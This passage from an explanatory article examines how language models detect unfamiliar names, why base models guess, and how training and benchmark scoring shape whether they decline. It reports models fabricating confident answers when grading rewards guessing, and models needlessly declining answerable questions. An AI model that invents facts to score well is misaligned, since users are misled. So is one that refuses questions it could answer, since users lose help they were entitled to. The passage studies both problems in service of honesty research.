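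The same latents also affect recall through the attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the pieces of a name at its last token, and later heads extract attributes from that token and move them to where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of the later heads promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity pattern reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity pattern increased it. In Gemma 2 2B, the reduction was significantly larger than the effect of a random latent in nine out of ten comparisons, but in the 9B model this was true of the top latent in only one.

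If the signal works this way in ordinary use, a model that wrongly classifies a name as unfamiliar could fail to recall facts it has learned about that name.

Asking a model whether it knows a name is not much help. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted the answer only a little.

### Declining as the default

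Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), they built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, using 30 million features, patterns comparable to latents. They traced how these features influenced one another on a single prompt, then strengthened or weakened them in the real model to see whether its reply changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

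When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it produced an apology for not finding a definitive record of him. In the tracing, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unknown names add to the activity of this group, but features that respond to almost any chat message already switch it on, so declining appears to be the default in a chat.

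For Michael Jordan, features tied to his name activate others that represent known entities and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group, which is on by default. When researchers boosted the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the known-answer features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

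If this account is right, the model replies "I have no information about Brennock Dosing" by default, unless the name triggers a signal of familiarity strong enough to suppress that reply, so the reply doesn't necessarily mean that the model searched its weights and found nothing.

The last two prompts asked for a paper by a named researcher. For Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name a paper, and none of the known-answer features was active. For Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and substantially suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and so attempted a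 question it could not answer. The experiment doesn't rule out that the weights held a correct title that Haiku failed to retrieve.

A larger study suggests that errors like this one are common and hard to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two open models 12,293 factual sentences to complete. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. Some wrong answers depended on the name as heavily as correct answers typically did. The paper's example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", an error produced by the strong link between Obama and Chicago. Other wrong answers barely depended on the name, as when a model with nothing stored about a person called Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

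On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors that read the internal activity of Llama 3 8B scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors like Portland and 0.48 to 0.69 on errors like Chicago. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, regardless of whether the result is true. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of completions were errors like Portland and 1% were errors like Chicago. For the most viewed subjects, the shares were 34% and 14%. A fabrication about a firm as obscure as Brennock Dosing may therefore be easier to detect from the model's internal activity than a mistake about a mid-sized brand.

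Lindsey and colleagues have reservations about their account. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, although the account suggests it should help. They also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity to produce interesting effects, and they take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

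### Does the model rely on the signal?

Ferrando and colleagues had also intervened forcefully, adding a pattern about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, returned to the same two latents in Gemma 2 2B and tested them at strengths that occur naturally. They confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering makes the model decline. Then they paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the unknown-entity latent's value from one into the other. They express the result as a fraction:

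share carried by the latent = change in abstention from copying the value ÷ natural difference in abstention

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the value raised the 10% to 60%, the latent would account for the entire difference, a share of 1. If it raised the 10% to 12%, the share would be 0.04. Che and Li found that only a small fraction of the difference carried over. Their tests did detect an effect at natural strengths for another direction, which governs refusals of instructions, so the method isn't simply too weak to detect effects.

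In another of their experiments, Gemma answered more accurately when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias. Copying the known-entity latent's value from the common-name question into the alias question did not restore the lost accuracy. Making a company's obscure trading name register as familiar would therefore probably not be enough for a model to recall what it has stored under the better-known name.

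These results suggest that the latents are good indicators of familiarity but are unlikely to determine the reply. The mechanism may involve many patterns at once. Che and Li tested a broader direction, the average difference between the model's activity on known and unknown entities, and got mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value strongly affected abstention but removing it had little effect, while in Gemma removal worked better than copying. They also cite Vicentino's replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and disabling several increased hallucination.

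*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. The directions that detect non-existent entities and those that steer the reply had a similarity of 0.12 to 0.20, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Most of its experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition.

Results from a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, are more encouraging. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) added a familiarity direction at a single layer. Moving one way along it raised refusals about well-known Polish entities from 24% to 100%, and moving the other way cut refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. This is also steering, so it has the weakness that Che and Li identified. But there is some evidence without steering too. Gemma declined to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes,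 mostly those its internal activity marked as less familiar. The same measure did not predict which obscure or invented athletes it would decline to answer questions about.

### Familiarity in other languages

Brzezinka's main experiment tested twelve models on the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, ranging from obscure to famous, and on 240 invented names. A simple classifier using the model's activity at the end of the question could tell real names from invented ones in all four model families. In the two families with substantial Polish training, the classifier's score also tended to be higher for names with more Wikipedia page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other two, Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation never exceeded 0.11.

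Two of the Polish models were general-purpose models that received further training on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. More exposure seems to make a crude distinction more graded.

The language of the question mattered less. Brzezinka changed the words around each name from Polish to English but left the name itself unchanged. Classifiers trained in one language kept 96 to 101% of their performance in the other. On names they had not been trained on, classifiers for the Polish Bielik models kept at least 98%, but those for the Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93%. English questions did not strengthen Gemma-4's signal, which suggests that the limiting factor was unfamiliar names rather than Polish grammar. Asking about a Slovenian manufacturer in English is therefore unlikely to make its name more familiar to the model.

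A model may also have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar and still not answer cautiously. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that declined to answer. Qwen3-14B could internally distinguish real names from invented ones, yet it answered confidently throughout and was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of entities.

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a question had a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The study covered eight languages, including Khmer and Lao. The classifiers transferred best between languages in the middle and upper-middle layers. Even at the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% accurate in Khmer. The model also made little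 use of this information. A hint that a question might have a false premise raised its score on such questions in Vietnamese from 20% to 44%. A false premise is a different problem from an unfamiliar name, though Xiao and colleagues report similar internal patterns for questions about non-existent entities.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Kandpal and colleagues treated rare facts as hard for models to learn. Calderon and colleagues argue that the best models store most of these facts and fail only at retrieving them.

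The evidence for this comes from comparing facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages studied with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap between rare and popular facts was therefore about four times as large for recall as for storage.

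Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it ran the other way. A model might therefore complete "Brennock Dosing makes…" correctly but fail to name Brennock when asked who makes metering pumps for small dairies. When given four options to choose from, models did no worse on the reversed questions.

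In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Missing facts were the main problem in the small model, but failed retrieval accounts for a larger share of errors as models grow. Some of the dispute therefore reflects differences in the models' sizes and dates.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts by another route. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

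K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

They computed K with scores that anyone can observe, such as the model's probability of writing each answer, and again with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If the probe ranks answers better than every observable score, the model has what they call hidden knowledge. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and product makers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

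The Volvo B58 was one of these products. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The example has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. When asked to judge whether each proposed answer was true, it ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, but the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

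Across all questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best observable score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 7.2% of questions, Gemma never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the standard answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked right answers above every wrong one.

Hidden knowledge explains only some of the models' errors. The models' ordinary answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 24%, and adding the correct answer to the list whenever the model had failed to produce it raised it to 32%. On the other two-thirds of questions, the probe scored a wrong answer highest even when the right one was on the list. A better probe might find more knowledge, but the models may lack many of these facts. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger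 models because of the cost.

A model may also fail to state a fact that can be read inside it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), models of up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about facts from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure entities. In a substantial fraction of failures, the first token of the right answer stood out in the middle layers against other answers of the same type, but the model chose a different token at the end. Common tokens can start with an advantage at that point, so a model may name a large city instead of the correct small town. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers, most models chose it in the majority of failures, but most of the complete answers were still wrong.

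None of these experiments included a firm as obscure as Brennock Dosing, but its owner could run a rough version of Calderon and colleagues' test by pasting in a newspaper story, stopping just before the firm's founding year, and having the model continue. If the model repeatedly gave the right year, that would suggest its weights store that fact. A wrong year would show little, because the story may not have been in the training text.

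### How thinking helps recall

Thinking before answering helps most with the facts a model recals least reliably. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. This may seem odd, since a question like where a band first played doesn't require any reasoning.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models recall facts, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions and counted how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts is not the main explanation.

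Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set built from templates. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and on SimpleQA-Verified performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. In one case, the model gave the wrong year, 2019, for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. A single "Let me think." did not help, but with enough filler the model gave the correct year, 2018.

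The content of the thinking matters as well. With thinking off, the same model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer away and supplied the remaining facts to the model with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, where writing down related facts creates a context from which the model can retrieve the one it needs. Priming may also be why the original passage helped in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

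Priming works less well when the related facts are false. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote while thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact was true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the difference arises because the model writes more false facts on harder questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

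This limits how much thinking can help with a very obscure name. A model that has stored several facts about the Ostrel range can use them to arrive at the weight of the Ostrel 3. With Brennock Dosing, it may have only the word "Dosing" to start from, and if it starts writing about hospital medication, each further sentence makes a false answer more likely.

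## How training sets a model's readiness to say it does not know

When a model has stored too little to answer a question, its training largely determines whether it guesses or says it does not know. A base model, which has had no post-training, mostly guesses. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a sentence about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it guessed that he played pickleball. When a user asked about him in a chat, it apologised for not knowing.

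### Why a base model guesses

People who write about an obscure firm usually know something about it. A trade directory lists what Brennock Dosing makes, and no directory prints an entry saying it has no information about the firm. A base model trained on such text therefore continues "Brennock Dosing makes" with a product.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue mathematically that a base model would make such errors even if its training text contained none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Use the model to sort them, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The errors in this sorting put a floor under the errors in the model's own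 writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. V/E is also small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If none of the birthdays appeared in the training text, the sorting can do little better than chance, so its error rate is close to 50% and the formula puts the model's own error rate close to 100%.

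Kalai and colleagues derive a second lower limit on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many things turn up only once, there are probably many more that did not turn up at all. A founding year that appears only on a small firm's own website is an example of a fact that appears once. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove this limit.

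The theorem assumes that people's questions cover the same subjects, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. It wouldn't hold, for example, for a user who asks only about small manufacturers. Repetition in the training text doesn't guarantee accuracy. References to books and articles tend to appear in several places, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores such lists less reliably than a database does.

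These results describe models before post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved a narrower version of the second lower bound. It also notes that post-training reduces hallucination but makes a model's probabilities a poorer guide to how often it is right.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can add examples of declining to the post-training data, but they must first find questions that the model being trained can't answer. A model that learns to decline questions it could have answered becomes less useful. Teaching it the missing facts at this stage can also lead to more hallucination. The 2025 preprint of the Kalai paper, from OpenAI, cites an experiment in which training on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

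Meta described its method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its stated principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and should not add knowledge. The procedure has six steps, shown here with Brennock Dosing as the example:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining text, such as a newspaper story about Brennock Dosing.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage, such as "What does Brennock Dosing make?"
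3. Collect several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 mark each answer as right or wrong, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 rate how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, and use it as training data.

The table applies the rule in step 6 to four possible sets of answers.

| Answers to "What does Brennock Dosing make?" | Does Llama 3 write a refusal? |
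|---|---|
| "Metering pumps" every time | No, because the answers are right |
| "Hospital software", "animal feed", "bottling machines" | Yes |
| "Metering pumps" once, then two wrong answers | No, because the answers are not consistently wrong |
| "A range of products" every time | No, because the answers are not informative |

Every question comes from a passage in the pretraining text, so the model may learn to decline questions about facts it has stored but fails to recall. The procedure also can't produce questions about firms that the pretraining text never mentions, so for those the model has to generalise from the refusals it has learned.

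Training of this kind can make a model much more likely to acknowledge that it can't answer. Google's first report on its Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), tested this with prompts that had no answer. Post-training raised the success rate from 0% to 70%, and it halved the rate of inaccurate responses on a separate set of factual prompts. But a test made up only of unanswerable prompts can't detect excess caution, because a model that declined everything would score 100%.

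### Why grading may teach models to guess

If developers can train models to decline, it is not obvious why models still guess. The preprint describes one striking case. DeepSeek-V3, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to the way developers grade their models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

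1. After pretraining, a model lacks many facts and can produce plausible wrong answers in their place.
2. Most prominent benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.
4. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores.
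5. Development therefore favours models that guess, which works against the training that teaches them to decline.

The second premise is well supported. The preprint examined ten popular benchmarks, covering subjects from science to software repair, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

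The third premise is that a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining, because a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p and declining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

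The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Kalai and colleagues plausibly assert that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, but they don't measure how strongly any benchmark influenced a particular model. GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, shows that a developer may release such a model even though declining lowers its accuracy. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though this kind of scoring has remained the norm.

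The argument is also weaker for the rarest entities than for moderately obscure ones. The benefit of guessing is p, which is 0.25 for a blind guess among four options. For a founding year with 500 equally likely values, p is 0.002, so a model graded only on right or wrong answers gains almost nothing by guessing when Brennock Dosing opened. Grading could still encourage such guesses if the habit of guessing on easier questions carries over to hopeless ones. That seems likely, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone.

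### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues propose grading that makes declining worthwhile when a model is unsure. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering is better than declining only when p is greater than t.

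For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same average score. (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same choices.

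A higher threshold prevents errors but also makes the model decline questions that it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model faces 400 questions about small firms. On 100 of them its best guess has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other three hundreds the chances are 70%, 40% and 5%. If the model knows these chances and follows the rule, the expected results are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost by declining |
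|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 205 | 195 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 160 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | 90 | 10 | 115 |

The same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples as the two ways researchers train models to abstain. A model rewarded with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else has no incentive to decline, but a penalty for wrong answers gives it one whenever its confidence is below the threshold.

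The result also depends on how well the model can predict whether its answer will be correct. If it can't distinguish questions it would get right 90% of the time from those it would get right 5% of the time, it can avoid errors only by declining both. This may be why Trust-Align 3B declined so many answerable *Minecraft* questions.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors without retraining on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows percentages calculated from the published scores, first before the check and then after it.

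| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost. Most users would probably welcome this, but the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

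Kalai and colleagues also recommend an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so the model can adjust to it. With a stated error penalty of 1 and no consistency check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so stating the penalty did not make them cautious enough.

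With an open rubric, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, a model has nothing to gain from declining, so the researchers changed the procedure and had each model choose the better of its two answers instead. The slight rise in accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that stating the rule removes the conflict between accuracy and caution.

### Objections and replies

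OpenAI argues that the problem will not disappear as models become more accurate, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find, so accuracy will never reach 100%. The preprint argues that web search does not eliminate the problem either, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

Another objection is that researchers have already built tests that penalise hallucination. Kalai and colleagues respond that a few such tests have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing, so they want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. This reply depends on the fourth premise, because adding more tests that penalise hallucination could work if developers gave their own factuality tests as much weight as the public rankings.

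Proponents of the open rubric concede that it has a weakness, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A test without a stated threshold is closer to ordinary use, where the model has to judge how much an error would matter. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. A buyer checking whether a pump is safe for milk would want a higher threshold than someone who is just curious about the firm that makes it, even if both typed the same words.

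The scoring rule also counts every reply as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. It has no category for "I think they make pumps, but I'm not certain", which may be the most useful reply to a question about Brennock Dosing. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like benchmarks to accommodate hedged answers too.

### How a model settles on answering or declining

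Nguyen and colleagues studied this choice inside ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first word. At that point, a model has a raw score for every token it could write next. The researchers listed tokens that begin admissions of ignorance, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then computed a margin:

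margin = highest score among tokens that begin an answer − highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance

The margin is the score of a model's most probable opening for an answer minus the score of its most probable opening for an admission of ignorance. It is positive when the model leans towards answering and negative when it leans towards declining. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Because probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, the opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as the other. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

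On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. It also favoured declining on 32% of questions that had an answer. The same models were therefore too ready to answer some questions and too reluctant to answer others, so making them more or less ready to answer all questions would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

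The researchers confirmed this by intervening in the models. They identified the components, typically about 5% of the total, that most influenced the margin. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining tended to act in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the preference that had built up. Strengthening the components that promoted declining up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening those that promoted answering had the opposite effects.

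However, removing the components that promoted answering made the models answer more. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help a model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The models already contained the information needed for a better decision. The researchers trained a small classifier to read the components' contributions separately instead of adding them into one margin. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin, and needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. On two sets of questions it had not been trained on, the classifier still beat the margin for every model, by an average of 6.9 points.

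None of these percentages estimates how often a model will guess about Brennock Dosing. One set of questions had no definitive answers, and the other two came with passages that might lack the information needed to answer. The question of what Brennock Dosing makes has a definite answer, which the model must recall from its weights. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their account, and a made-up description of a real firm is one of these.

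### Roles and written instructions

A model's readiness to admit ignorance also depends on the role it is playing. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it was given no role or told it was a graduate student.

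The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that features for role-playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" response, although the model could calculate the answer. A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered while playing a preschooler, and switching it on made the model more likely to decline in that role. This is one case in one model, but it shows that "I don't know" can result from the character a model has adopted. A business that gives its chatbot the role of a junior receptionist might make it decline more questions about the business's suppliers.

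Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the document includes default behaviour on honesty and factuality, and they introduce tests of how well models follow it. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

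By this ranking, a non-recognition reply about Brennock Dosing is better than a fabricated identity and worse than a true description. But the ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers, because it is consistent with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one-ninth of a point, the model should answer when it is more than 10% sure, while a penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. The developer has to choose the penalty when designing the training, and this choice greatly affects how often the model says it has never heard of a small firm.

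Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful while also being honest. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the qualities listed under honesty include being truthful and calibrated. A calibrated model would express only as much confidence about a little-known firm as its information justifies, but this does not settle when it should decline to answer. "Brennock Dosing probably makes pumps, though I'm going by the name" could meet the standard as well as "I don't know", provided that such guesses are right about as often as "probably" implies.

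## Calibrated uncertainty and how a non-recognition reply differs from it

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* illustrates this with a weather forecaster. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many answers given with the same confidence. If a model writes that Brennock Dosing probably makes pumps, and the firm does make pumps, "probably" may still have been too weak or too strong.

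The reply "I have no information about Brennock Dosing" includes no probability that could be checked for calibration. The user learns that the model declined to answer, but not how close it came to answering.

### One hundred obscure firms

Suppose a user asks two models what each of 100 obscure firms makes. Both models have learned the same things and have the same best guess for every firm. One, the yes-or-no model, replies "I'm not familiar with that firm" whenever its guess has less than a 50% chance of being right, a threshold the user can't see. Otherwise it states its guess without a probability. The other, the percentage model, always gives its guess and the probability that it is right.

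| Firms | Yes-or-no model | Percentage model | Right guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Plain answer | Answer, 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 20 | Plain answer | Answer, 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 60 | "Not familiar" | Answer, 10% | 6 | 54 |

Someone who trusts every answer from the yes-or-no model gets 30 right and 10 wrong, and trusting the percentage model whenever it states more than 50% gives the same 30 and the same 10. But the percentages show where the errors are likely to be. A buyer with time to phone 20 firms would phone the ones marked 60% and catch 8 of the 10 errors. With only yes-or-no answers, the buyer would have to pick 20 of the 40 firms at random and would catch about 5.

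The percentage model also gives 60 low-confidence guesses, six of which are right. These guesses could help someone who is about to search the web, but could mislead someone who ignores the percentages.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

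The percentage model scores 0, which is perfect. If it had stated 80% for every firm, it would have been right 36% of the time and scored 0.44.

The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The percentage model scores 0.12, and a model that always gave a probability of 80% would score 0.42.

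A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gave 36% for all 100 firms would also have an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a similar example. One model gives 90% every time and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second has a worse ECE (0.16 against 0), but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is slightly better (0.07 against 0.09).

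A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The percentage model scores 0.86, and a model that always states the same number scores 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, so halving every stated percentage would leave it unchanged.

Selective answering means answering only some questions, and it has two measures: coverage, the share of questions answered, and accuracy on those questions. The yes-or-no model has 40% coverage and 75% accuracy. With perfect knowledge of its own errors it could have reached 90%, because 36 right guesses were available to fill 40 answers. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this limit as a first check on any system that can decline:

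accuracy on answered questions ≤ accuracy on all questions ÷ coverage

In one study, models diagnosed real patients from their clinical findings. On ultra-rare diseases, eight small open models ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. Even if the best of them answered only the tenth of cases it was most likely to get right, and chose those cases perfectly, its accuracy could not exceed 46%. Better confidence estimates can't raise that limit, because they don't add correct answers. Larger models ranked the right disease first in 15.8 to 22.4% of cases, so they could in principle answer a tenth of the cases reliably. Similarly, a model that has stored almost nothing about small manufacturers can be reliable only by declining nearly every question about them.

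### Is "not familiar" a report of confidence?

One can defend the yes-or-no reply as a one-bit report of confidence. On this view, "not familiar" means that the model puts its chance of being right below the threshold, and a plain answer means that it puts it above.

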